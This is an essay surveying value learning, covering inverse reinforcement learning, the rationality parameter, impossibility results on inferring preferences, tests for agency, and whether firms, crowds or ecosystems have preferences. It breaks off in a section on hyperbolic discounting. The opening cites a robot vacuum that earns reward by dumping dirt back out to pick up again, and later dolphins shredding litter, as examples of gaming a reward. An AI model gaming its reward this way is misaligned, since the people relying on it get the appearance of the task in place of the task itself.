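# Whose Values? Choosing Which Agent or Aggregate to Model When Inferring Human Values from Behaviour

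## Inferring values from behaviour, and the prior choice of whom to model

Value learning is the attempt to infer what someone wants from evidence such as their behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. The field exists largely because people are bad at writing goals down. In a textbook example, a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for every bit of dirt it picks up, and the robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes the hope that data on human behaviour could supply a better goal than any designer could write. The most ambitious version would infer a utility function (which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers) covering everything a human cares about. Shah doubts that this version is the right one to aim for.

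Researchers have taken the "someone" in the definition to be a single person demonstrating a task, a user at home, a crowd of paid raters or the whole of humanity. It could also be a household, a species or an ecosystem. The choice needs care because researchers can fit a utility function to nearly anything with a record of behaviour, whether or not it wants anything.

### How inference from choice works

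The main family of methods is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Arora and Doshi (2018), in a survey of the field, define as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. IRL starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The reward function is more useful than a copy of the behaviour. A system that has a driver's reward function can plan a route on roads the driver never saw, and perhaps drive them better than the driver would, while an imitator can at best match the driver.

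The search requires a rationality model, an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, including mistaken ones. The usual one is the noisy-choice or Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(b × utility). Here b measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At b = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as b grows, the probability concentrates on the best option.

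Take a person who chooses between an apple and a bun on a hundred days and takes the apple on 88 of them. With two options the model reduces to

P(apple) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × [u(apple) − u(bun)])).

The researcher looks for the value of b × [u(apple) − u(bun)] that makes the record most likely, which is the one that sets P(apple) to 0.88. The odds are then 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1. The natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, so b times the utility difference is about 2.

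The record determines only the product of b and the utility difference, which is 2. A b of 1 with a difference of 2 fits it, and describes a rather careless person who likes apples a good deal more than buns. A b of 4 with a difference of 0.5 fits it equally well, and describes a careful person who barely prefers apples. Watching for another thousand days would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not show how it divides between b and the utility difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says more generally that nobody can identify b without a calibration reward function, meaning some choices for which the utilities are already known.

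For one person with one steady b, this does little harm. Utility has no natural unit, and if a pear were added to the menu, the record would still show whether the gap between apple and bun is larger or smaller than the gap between apple and pear. It becomes a problem when we compare him with a second person. Suppose she takes the bun 73% of the time, so her product is about 1 in the bun's favour. If both people have the same b, the apple matters twice as much to him as the bun does to her. If his b is 4 and hers is 1, his stake is 0.5 and hers is 1, so the bun should be chosen. Whoever sets b for each of them is making an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss, perhaps without noticing.

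Guessing b badly also causes practical problems. A designer who sets it too high treats every slip as a considered preference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from experiments and theory, that overestimating b is particularly harmful to reward inference. It also reports that a noisy-choice model with a learned b can approximate many known systematic biases, which gives some support for using the formula even though it is false in detail.

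The formula leaves two further gaps. The first is that the same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and values. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), a shopper named Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. His choice fits equally well with liking anchovies and with liking tuna but misreading the label. The second gap is that some wants never show up in behaviour. Most people would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, and most have never had occasion to show it. De Font-Reaulx's remedy is to infer values from other values. For example, a woman who wants to avoid the flu and believes that vaccination helps will value vaccination. This seems right for a person, but it depends on one mind holding both the belief and the want, which may not be true of a crowd or a species.

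### Where the agent stops and the environment begins

All of this assumes that the researcher knows whose choices are in the record. Most IRL methods model the observed agent and its environment as a Markov decision process (Arora and Doshi, 2021). Such a process consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward. In the standard set-up, the researcher specifies everything except the reward, including the boundary between agent and environment, and the algorithm infers the reward.

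The same record of behaviour usually allows several choices of whom to model. An example would be a complete log of fishing on one stretch of coast, including every boat's movements, every catch and every price.

| Modelled agent | Its actions | Its environment |
|---|---|---|
| One fisher | Where to go today, how long to stay out | Fish, weather, prices, every other boat |
| The fleet | How many boats work each ground, the total catch | Fish, weather, buyers, the town's rules |
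| The town | The fleet's catch, harbour rules, licences | Fish stocks, outside markets, national law |
| The human species | All human fishing, here and elsewhere | Fish populations, the ocean, the climate |

When the fisher is the modelled agent (the entity to which the method ascribes preferences), rival boats are part of the environment, and heavy fishing is one skipper's sensible response to the other skippers' nets. When the fleet is the modelled agent, those boats are part of the agent, and the same log entries become evidence that the fleet prefers fish today over fish next year.

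Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the boundary of nearly any agent can plausibly be drawn in many places. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. They also give the example of a learning program built on a neural network. The agent could include all the network's layers and the program's random-number generator, or only the last few layers, and this choice can change even basic quantities such as the optimal policy.

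Abel and colleagues go on to call the commitments behind any such frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples require. They acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and that they offer no formal proof. An older paper, *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), starts from similar puzzles, such as whether the United States is a separate organism from Canada given the trade and migration between them. It reaches the milder view that people draw boundaries around parts of the world that are relatively connected and stable. By that standard, a person is a better candidate than a person plus some nearby furniture. But connection and stability come in degrees, and a well-run fleet might have a fair amount of both.

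Value learning research has mostly passed over the question of whom to model. A commenter on Shah's essay objected that pointing at what "the human" is would itself be hard, and Shah replied that the next four essays in the series made nearly all of the commenter's points except that one. Other researchers have answered the question without discussing it. Arora and Doshi, for example, illustrate IRL with cars merging onto a freeway, where an analyst uses stored trajectories to learn the safety and speed preferences of "a typical driver". This typical driver is not one of the real drivers, and if half of them were timid and half were pushy, the method could infer moderate preferences that none of them has.

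### Standing, measurement, aggregation and the chooser

Choosing whom to model is easy to confuse with related choices. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) separates three decisions that designers must make if they want an AI system to follow society's values: standing (who or what belongs to the group whose values count), measurement (how to find out each member's values), and aggregation (how to combine those values into one view that can guide the system).

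Baum's running example is the driverless car. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives standing only to them, so it may well drive fast and expose everyone outside to more pollution. Even with a single occupant, the result depends on how her values are measured. An environmentalist who likes to drive fast will get a fast car if the system watches her drive and an efficient one if it asks her how she ought to drive, and either result has some claim to be her real view. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount the future, with estimates running from −6% to infinity, and attributes much of the spread to differences in procedure. Aggregation adds another problem, because three people can rank three options so that a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

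Designers cannot leave these decisions to the machine. Any process that reconsiders who has standing must begin with some set of participants, and the outcome depends on that set. For example, women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites Baum and agrees that social choice processes seem unable to settle the deeper questions of standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum concludes that the case for basing AI on society's values is weaker than it looks. This follows only in part, because although designers can't build such a system without taking an ethical position, those who write the ethics in directly also have to decide whether future generations or animals matter, as Baum himself points out.

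Answering Baum's measurement question, which concerns the values of each member, requires behaviour that has already been sorted by member. That sorting depends on a separate decision about which system to treat as the chooser. Suppose a family of five shares a supermarket loyalty card, and the designer grants standing to all five, measures their values by their purchases and intends to weigh everyone equally. If the inference treats the card's record as one shopper's, it produces no individual utilities to weigh, so the equal weighting never takes place. The designer instead gets the preferences of a fictional single shopper, shaped mostly by whoever does the shopping.

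Making choices may be neither sufficient nor necessary for standing. A supplier may find it useful to model a company as an agent to forecast its orders, but few people would infer that the company's wishes deserve a place beside those of its staff. A forest or a future generation may have standing yet offer no behaviour from which to infer a choice. Baum suggests that such cases call for a proxy, a living person who speaks for the absent party. The resulting evidence is about the proxy, so the modelled agent is a person with opinions about the absent party.

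### A short history of targets

The early technical work modelled a single demonstrator. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, which in effect sets the rationality parameter b to infinity. They wanted to use this method to teach a machine a skill and to find out what reward "a natural system" is optimising, and they didn't limit what that system might be. They also recognised that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, and proposed rules of thumb for picking one.

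Four years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) took all of humanity as the target. It proposed that a very powerful AI system should carry out the "coherent extrapolated volition of humankind", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up farther together. In the paper's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. The proposal extends this reasoning to everyone and extrapolates much further from what they currently ask for. The system would extrapolate each person's volition and act where the results agree, taking strength into account, so that a strong, clear preference in 10% of people might outweigh a muddled one in 60%. If the extrapolation proved too chaotic, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. The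 system would therefore model individuals rather than humanity as a single agent, and the proposal depends on their extrapolated volitions agreeing on enough.

Yudkowsky considered granting each individual their own wish but rejected it as a starting point, partly because the programmers would have to define an individual correctly on the first attempt. His hard cases included infants and people with Alzheimer's disease. He preferred to start with the humans alive today and let the majority of their extrapolated volitions decide whether to admit chimpanzees in a later round. Baum's point about the franchise applies here, since chimpanzees would be admitted only if humans wanted them to be. Yudkowsky conceded much of this in advance, writing that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

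Most research went back to smaller targets. According to the forum reference page *Value Learning*, Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that an agent should assign probabilities to a pool of possible utility functions and act on the expected value across the pool. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2016, modelled this sort of uncertainty as a game between one human and one robot. Both players are scored by the human's reward function, but only the human knows it at the start, so the robot benefits from watching the human, who in turn has reason to teach it. The basic game doesn't cover a couple who share a robot and disagree about the thermostat, because it has only one human player. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, found that research on implementing social choice in AI still focused mainly on learning the values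 of a single subject.

Training today's language models again involves inferring values from many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict those comparisons by scoring answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. The formula is the same as for the apple and the bun, with two answers in place of the two foods. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that developers typically fix one b across all raters and all comparisons. The calculation then treats the raters as a single noisy person. Eighty-eight people who always prefer one answer and twelve who always prefer the other produce the same tally as one person who picks the first answer 88 times out of 100.

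Horter and colleagues relax half of this assumption. They used a second language model to estimate how likely each comparison was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered b for the suspect ones. In their training data, biased answers by default won three times as often as correct ones, yet the resulting model still chose the unbiased answer more often than a model trained the ordinary way. The method separates b from utility by using outside knowledge of what counts as a mistake. Such knowledge is available for the test questions, which come with a correct or least biased answer, but is much harder to get for questions of taste or politics. The method also keeps the other half of the assumption, that one reward function fits everybody.

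Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that work on value alignment tends to combine people's values in this way, often implicitly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests that the voters could be ethical principles instead of people, with each principle ranking the system's possible outputs. It gives Constitutional AI, a training method that judges outputs against a written list of principles, as a possible example. A principle has no behaviour to observe, so someone or something has to decide how it would rank two answers. In Constitutional AI, a language model makes many of these decisions.

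## When a system can be said to have preferences

A complete record of behaviour can still leave open what a system wants, or whether it wants anything at all. In the example of the apple and the bun, the record could not separate the strength of a man's taste from his carefulness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, proved much more generally that an observer can learn nothing about what someone wants from their behaviour without assuming something about how that person gets from wants to actions.

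### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann describe behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. An explanation of a policy has two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p is whatever turns those wants into actions, with all its skill, bias and confusion. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if

p(R) = π.

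The observer is assumed to know the person's entire policy already, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so that the argument does not depend on a shortage of data.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the given policy. A man who runs out of burning buildings could therefore have a reward function that ranks burning above everything else, if his planner is bad enough at maximizing it. Watching him for longer would not rule this out, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

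This ignorance can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a robot acts for the man, and under some reward function R the best available policy scores 10 and the worst scores −10. Whatever the robot does scores some number x under R and −x under −R. It falls short of the best score by 10 − x if R is right and by 10 + x if −R is right. One of those shortfalls must be at least 10, which is half of the largest possible shortfall. The man's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, so observing him does not reduce the risk.

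Scientists meet similar problems all the time, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually respond by preferring simple explanations. Later in 2018 the same two researchers showed that this doesn't work here. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then give three absurd pairs that are compatible with any policy and very short. For a herd of cattle that walks to the river at noon and back up the hill at dusk, the pairs are:

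- A perfectly rational planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the herd in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- A perfectly anti-rational planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives −1 for whatever the herd does and 0 for anything else.
- An indifferent planner, which produces the herd's actual behaviour whatever the reward, and a reward function that is zero everywhere.

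Any compatible pair has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The absurd pairs add only a line or two to that program. A believable explanation of a person has to contain much more, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A believable explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

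Favouring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If a planner and a reward function plausibly explain the person's behaviour, the pair with both negated predicts the same behaviour, and its description is only two minus signs longer.

These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the believable explanation is the single symbol 0. For languages in which operations such as "take the maximum" are short, Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest available. They only conjecture that believable pairs are more complex. In support, they note that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions, so choosing one judgement adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. The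 conjecture seems plausible, and the problem of reversed signs would remain even if it were wrong.

The perfectly rational pair, which treats a policy as perfectly maximising some reward function, matters most for the choice of whom to model because it exists for every policy. A researcher who looks for a reward function that a herd or a market maximises will always find one. For example, if the price of wheat rises after a bad harvest, the researcher can assign a reward of 1 to rising prices after bad harvests, and the market maximises that reward perfectly. If the price had fallen, a different reward function would have fitted just as well. Since some reward function would fit whatever the market did, the fit is no evidence that the market has preferences.

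A fit becomes informative once the researcher limits the possible planners and reward functions in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred the restaurant preferences of simulated diners. The diners had only six possible planners, none of them anti-rational. Some diners were noisily rational, some strayed into a nearby doughnut shop without foreseeing it, and some foresaw the temptation. Each of these three types also had a version that was unsure which restaurants were open. With so few planners, the inference worked fairly well, although some results still had the form "either this diner is very noisy or he doesn't foresee his own temptations".

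### What people assume about one another

People infer each other's wants every day and often agree about who is being irrational. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

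The earlier preprint gives the example of a spelling bee contestant who has to spell "normative". He says N, O, A, then swears, calls himself an idiot, blushes and looks at his feet. Everyone in the room concludes that he wanted to spell the word correctly. His behaviour alone doesn't prove this, since he could have wanted to misspell the word and then blush. The audience reaches its conclusion by assuming that regret and embarrassment are evidence about what a person was trying to do.

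Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions could be enough to train a machine to judge many new cases as people would. They don't want the machine to treat shame as the thing to minimise, because that would be a poor summary of what people want. Simplicity becomes useful again at this stage, because one rule that covers every display of shame is simpler than a separate rule for each.

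The assumptions probably extend to some non-human systems. A dog that grabs a hot sausage, yelps and drops it provides much the same evidence as the contestant, and dogs resemble us enough for the comparison to be reasonable. An ant provides far less. Nobody can tell from market prices alone whether a fall was a mistake or a fulfilled wish, though commentators may call the market disappointed. A firm is harder to place because it has procedures for labelling its own acts as mistakes, such as audits, restated accounts and product recalls. But managers and lawyers write the documents, which may reveal more about those people than about the firm. For a herd or a forest, researchers have no shared human practice to draw on and have to make up the assumptions.

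### Three tests for agency

A more modest aim is to establish whether a system has goals at all. The best-known approach is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, in which the observer predicts from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. For Dennett, a system counts as an agent to the extent that the intentional stance lets the observer predict its behaviour more accurately or more easily.

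Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss some of Dennett's cases. Someone who supposes that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Their example of a game-playing program is the part of AlphaGo that picks moves in Go. Describing it mechanically requires a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

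Dennett's criterion has no threshold, and it depends on the observer, since an engineer with a wiring diagram gains less from the intentional stance than a visitor does. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to an observer and try to make it exact. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over a set of possible devices, which map inputs directly to outputs. Let A be its probability averaged over a set of possible agents, each of which has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it. If the observer begins by giving agents and devices equal probability, Bayes' rule yields

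P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

One experiment estimated whether a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons was an agent or a device. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each possible device chose its next move from its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 100 trillion sets of rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. When it took a clumsy route to the blue balloon, using 66 steps instead of 36, it was still classed as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. When it moved randomly, the probability that it was a device was 92%.

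The results depend on which agent and device models are included. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, but none of the agent models had the goal of staying near walls, and including one could have changed the result. A triangle that changed its target halfway was classified as an agent only when the agent models allowed goals to change.

The result also depends on the priors. If the prior probability of a device depends only on the length of its program, any agent can be rewritten as a device with a fixed amount of extra code, so agent models can never score more than a fixed margin above device models. Penalising devices for computing time as well removes this limit, but then nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

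This method deals with one of the absurd pairs. A reward function that lists whatever the system does is as long as the list itself, so calling the system an agent doesn't shorten the description. The method doesn't deal with reversed signs, because an agent that hates the magenta balloon and always picks the worst action for its own goal would also go straight there, and it takes about as long to describe. Orseau and colleagues leave such agents out of the set they consider. The test can therefore support the claim that the triangle's movements are organised around the magenta balloon, but concluding that the triangle likes the balloon requires assuming that it doesn't plan against its own goal.

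In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this approach. First, the description of very simple behaviour, such as a single choice between left and right, is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. Second, the test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, so the test might classify it as an agent with that goal. Their own criterion is that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock fails this criterion because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

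The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has had time to learn this, it goes left. It would also switch if the ice became so slippery that it usually ended up on the side it hadn't chosen.

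Further experiments separate ends from means. The experimenter can arrange things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter also has to check that the mouse stops adjusting altogether when its choices have no effects, which would show that it had been adjusting for the sake of those effects.

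Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies the decisions, the goals and the agents they belong to. The experimenter must be able to change how each part of the world responds to the others, in ways that the agents can notice, which is feasible in a simulation but very hard in an economy. Every agent must also choose optimally. This second assumption also resolves the problem of reversed signs, which the experiments cannot do, because a mouse that hated cheese and always chose badly would adjust in the same way as one that liked cheese and always chose well.

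### From a thermostat to a firm

The table applies the three criteria to five systems. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat and the firm; the river, the ant colony and the crowd are new cases.

| System | Does the intentional stance help prediction? | Agent model or device model? | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | About even | No, unless its designers count as part of it |
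| River | Very little | Device | No, if the model includes the water level |
| Ant colony | Yes, for someone who can't follow single ants | Probably agent | Often, after a delay |
| Crowd leaving a stadium | Somewhat | Depends on how orderly it is | Yes, if people learn of the change |
| Firm | Yes | Agent, unless it sets prices by a fixed formula | Yes, if its managers learn of the change |

Kenton and colleagues conclude that an already installed thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, they conclude that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy isn't, because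 it has stopped adapting.

For value learning, it seems right to attribute the wish for a warm room to the people who built or bought the thermostat rather than to the thermostat itself. Extending the argument to animals would raise the question of whether evolution, which made them, seeks anything.

Whether the river seems to adapt its behaviour depends on which variables we model. At a fork, the water takes the lower channel wherever that channel leads, as a device would. But if someone dams the lower channel far downstream, the water backs up until it spills into the other one. In a model that records only which channel the water takes, the river seems to have changed its policy because its old route stopped reaching the sea. In a model that also includes the water level at the fork, the rule "flow downhill" stays the same throughout, so the river no longer seems to have changed its policy.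 Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables are in the model.

An ant colony is a better candidate for having preferences. Ants mark their routes with scent, and more ants follow the stronger trails. If the food at the end of one trail runs out, the scent fades and the traffic moves elsewhere, so the colony changes its behaviour when its foraging stops yielding food. But a colony with a heavily marked trail may keep using it after a shorter route opens. Someone who tracks every ant could also predict all of this from simple rules about scent, without assuming that the colony has a goal. Whether the agent model beats the device model therefore depends on whether the researcher has recorded the individual ants or only the colony as a whole.

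If stewards close one gate of a stadium and announce it, the departing crowd heads for the other gates. That satisfies the criterion in *Discovering Agents*, but each person is adapting individually. Kenton and colleagues report a related flaw in their procedure, which assigns all the decisions of a human and a robot to a single agent when the two share one utility function. It could do the same to a crowd if the researcher recorded only one outcome, such as how many people had got out. At a railway station, where people are heading for different trains, the procedure would find no single goal. So the stadium crowd may look like an agent only because its members happen to want compatible things.

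A firm that sets its price to make a profit, and would change it on learning that its customers had become more price-sensitive, does well on all three tests. A firm that always charges cost plus 30% is closer to the thermostat, since the fixed rule predicts its prices perfectly and doesn't respond to customers. It would count as an agent only if its managers would revise the rule once it stopped working.

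The employees can still be agents too. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning program in which one part chooses actions and another advises it on those choices. In a detailed model these are two agents, in a coarser model they are one, and both models are accurate. Similarly, a group and its members may all be agents at the same time.

### Counting every structure

With these tests, the researcher has to decide which systems count. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, avoids the decision by counting everything. Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that satisfies preferences most overall. Formal versions usually start with a list of individuals and their utility functions, but Oesterheld wanted one that starts with only a physical world.

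The world he uses is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that each have one of a few possible states and change step by step according to a fixed rule. Nothing in it has the label "agent". A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states at one time. For each structure s and each possible utility function u, Oesterheld applies Bayes' theorem:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

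Suppose someone wants to maximise u and is choosing a structure to place in the world at that moment. In the formula, P(s | u) is the probability that this person, if roughly rational, would pick s. P(u) is the prior plausibility of u as a goal, which could be higher for simpler goals. P(s) is the overall probability of picking s across all goals. A structure that is unusually good at bringing about some outcome therefore gets a high probability of wanting it.

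The welfare of s is the average of all utility functions, weighted by these probabilities and evaluated on the whole history of the world. Total welfare adds this up over every structure at every time:

total welfare = sum over times, sum over structures s, sum over u, of P(u | s) × u(history).

For example, suppose there are only two possible utility functions. G, which rewards histories with many live cells, has a prior of 0.1. The other, which is constant and so represents indifference to what happens, has a prior of 0.9. Consider two patterns, one that spreads fast and one that is debris. An indifferent chooser would pick either pattern with probability 0.001. A chooser with utility function G would pick the fast-spreading pattern with probability 0.2, so the probability that this pattern has utility function G is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0009), or about 96%. The same chooser would pick the debris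 with probability only 0.0001, so the probability that the debris has utility function G is about 1%.

If we lower the prior on G from 0.1 to 0.001, the probability for the fast-spreading pattern drops from 96% to about 17%, although nothing in the world has changed. Oesterheld acknowledges that these priors are subjective.

The amount of debris is also a problem. A million pieces, each with a 1% probability of having some trivial goal, would together outweigh the pattern by about ten thousand to one if the goals were on the same scale. Oesterheld admits that trivial agents might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the sum. He also sets aside the question of how to scale each utility function. Doubling a utility function leaves the preferences the same but doubles their weight in the total, so the formula still requires interpersonal comparisons.

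Oesterheld equates the goal of a structure with the goal of someone who would have chosen that structure. This raises another difficulty for evolved animals, because a chooser who wanted as many descendants as possible might explain an animal's body better than one who wanted what the animal wants. The formula could then assign a preference for having children to a person who lacks that preference.

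Counting every structure also means counting some things many times, because the sum has a separate term for every finite set of cells, even when the sets overlap. For example, the glider, a moving pattern in Conway's Game of Life (the best-known cellular automaton), has five live cells. In a patch of 15 cells that includes them, 1,024 different sets contain all five, because each of the other ten cells can be in or out. Bayes' theorem doesn't correct for this, because adding a cell that is irrelevant to every goal lowers P(s | u) and P(s) by the same factor, which cancels out.

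The repetition would be harmless if it multiplied every agent equally. We have no reason to expect that, because a large pattern that still works with a few cells missing has many more near-copies than a small, fragile one.

Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, discusses the same problem for conscious minds, and credits early drafts of Oesterheld's paper as a possible influence. In one of his examples, his body is one system, and his body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of his forehead is another. He also considers a thought experiment in which the population of China reproduces the workings of a brain by telephone. If the result is a mind, the same population without one unimportant caller might be a second mind. Counting only the smallest minds would ignore the collective one, and counting only the largest would ignore the citizens, who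 are still conscious while they make the calls.

Tomasik finds it somewhat promising to describe the kind of processing that matters, such as a certain kind of fear, and count only the smallest systems that carry it out. This excludes the air, but someone must decide which kinds of processing matter, which is close to the choice Oesterheld hoped to avoid. Tomasik still picks out the most obvious individuals at each obvious level of organisation, an approach he calls "hacky".

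### Whether there are true values or true agents to find

Charlie Steiner argues in *Goodhart*, the last post in the series "Reducing Goodhart", that a person has no unique set of true values for a machine to discover. People are physical systems, and inferring preferences from a physical system means choosing a model of it. Several models may fit the same brain equally well. Steiner holds that they can all be acceptable, and that we shouldn't treat them as competing guesses about the person's true values.

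The series takes its name from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when someone optimises for it. Steiner mentions dolphins that get a reward for each piece of litter they bring in and learn to tear the litter into smaller pieces. In value learning, the usual worry is that a machine's estimate of our values will be slightly wrong, and that optimising hard for it will produce terrible results by the standard of our true values. If there are no true values, the worry is instead that different models of a person, which agree reasonably well in ordinary life, will disagree in extreme situations, where the idea of the person's preferences may stop making sense. Steiner advises keeping the world away from such situations and modelling people in the ways they want to be modelled.

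A commenter objected that an AI system meant to invent new technology may have only unfamiliar options, so it can't always avoid unfamiliar situations. The approach is also circular, because a machine needs some model of people before it can find out how they want to be modelled. Steiner acknowledges this and considers it acceptable. It may well be acceptable for people, because they can object to a model and the machine can revise it. But the approach gives no guidance about a river or a species, since neither can object.

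It also assumes that humans are the systems whose preferences should be inferred. Steiner lists as an unsolved problem how a machine with a simple starting point could learn that humans are what it should learn about. Vanessa Kosoy's method for finding an AI system's user is one attempt to solve this problem.

The same doubt applies to agents. A natural kind is a category, such as gold, that reflects a real division in the world regardless of people's interests. Several of the works above suggest that agency isn't one. Orseau and colleagues hold that every physical system can be described either as an agent or as a device. Tomasik thinks we draw the line between an agent and its environment around a piece of physics when it suits us. Abel and colleagues' view that agency is frame-dependent leads to the same conclusion.

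Agency can depend on a frame of reference and still be a matter of fact. Velocity depends on a frame too, but nobody chooses a car's speed relative to the road. Similarly, once a researcher has fixed the variables, an experiment can show whether the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves. This argument works against the claim that agency is merely a way of talking, but less well against the claim that the choice of variables is arbitrary, because the river could pass or fail depending on whether anyone had recorded the water level. But recording the level gives better predictions of what the river will do next, which is a good reason to prefer the model that includes it.

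Alternatively, the word may cover more than one category. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the criterion from *Discovering Agents*, calls it "functional agency", and separates it from conscious experience. It also observes that AI researchers apply looser conditions to agency than people do when discussing humans. A firm could then be a functional agent without having wants in the way an employee does.

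Value learning can probably proceed without settling whether agency is a natural kind. A researcher can check whether a judgement about a system's preferences stays the same under reasonable changes to the system's boundary and the variables used to describe it. A person who learns that a bridge is closed will take another route, whether or not the model includes her clothes, her phone or the air around her. The judgement about a thermostat changes when the researcher counts its designers as part of the system, and the judgement about a crowd may change when the researcher records where each person was going.

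## One person whose preferences change or conflict

The preferences a model infers for a person can depend greatly on how much of her life it includes, but depend little on whether it includes her phone or her coat. A record of behaviour may cover weeks or decades, and a method that attributes the whole record to one agent assumes that the agent's preferences stayed the same throughout. But people break diets they meant to keep and come to love jobs they took reluctantly, so even a single human may not be one agent in the sense these methods require.

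### Plans that people later reverse

Most people care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it. Economists represent this by multiplying the utility of an outcome by a discount factor that shrinks as the delay d grows. Under exponential discounting the factor is δ^d, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, so every extra day of waiting removes the same proportion of the value. Under hyperbolic discounting the factor is

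1 / (1 + kd),

where k sets how steep the discounting is. The first day of waiting then costs a great deal and the thirty-first hardly anything.

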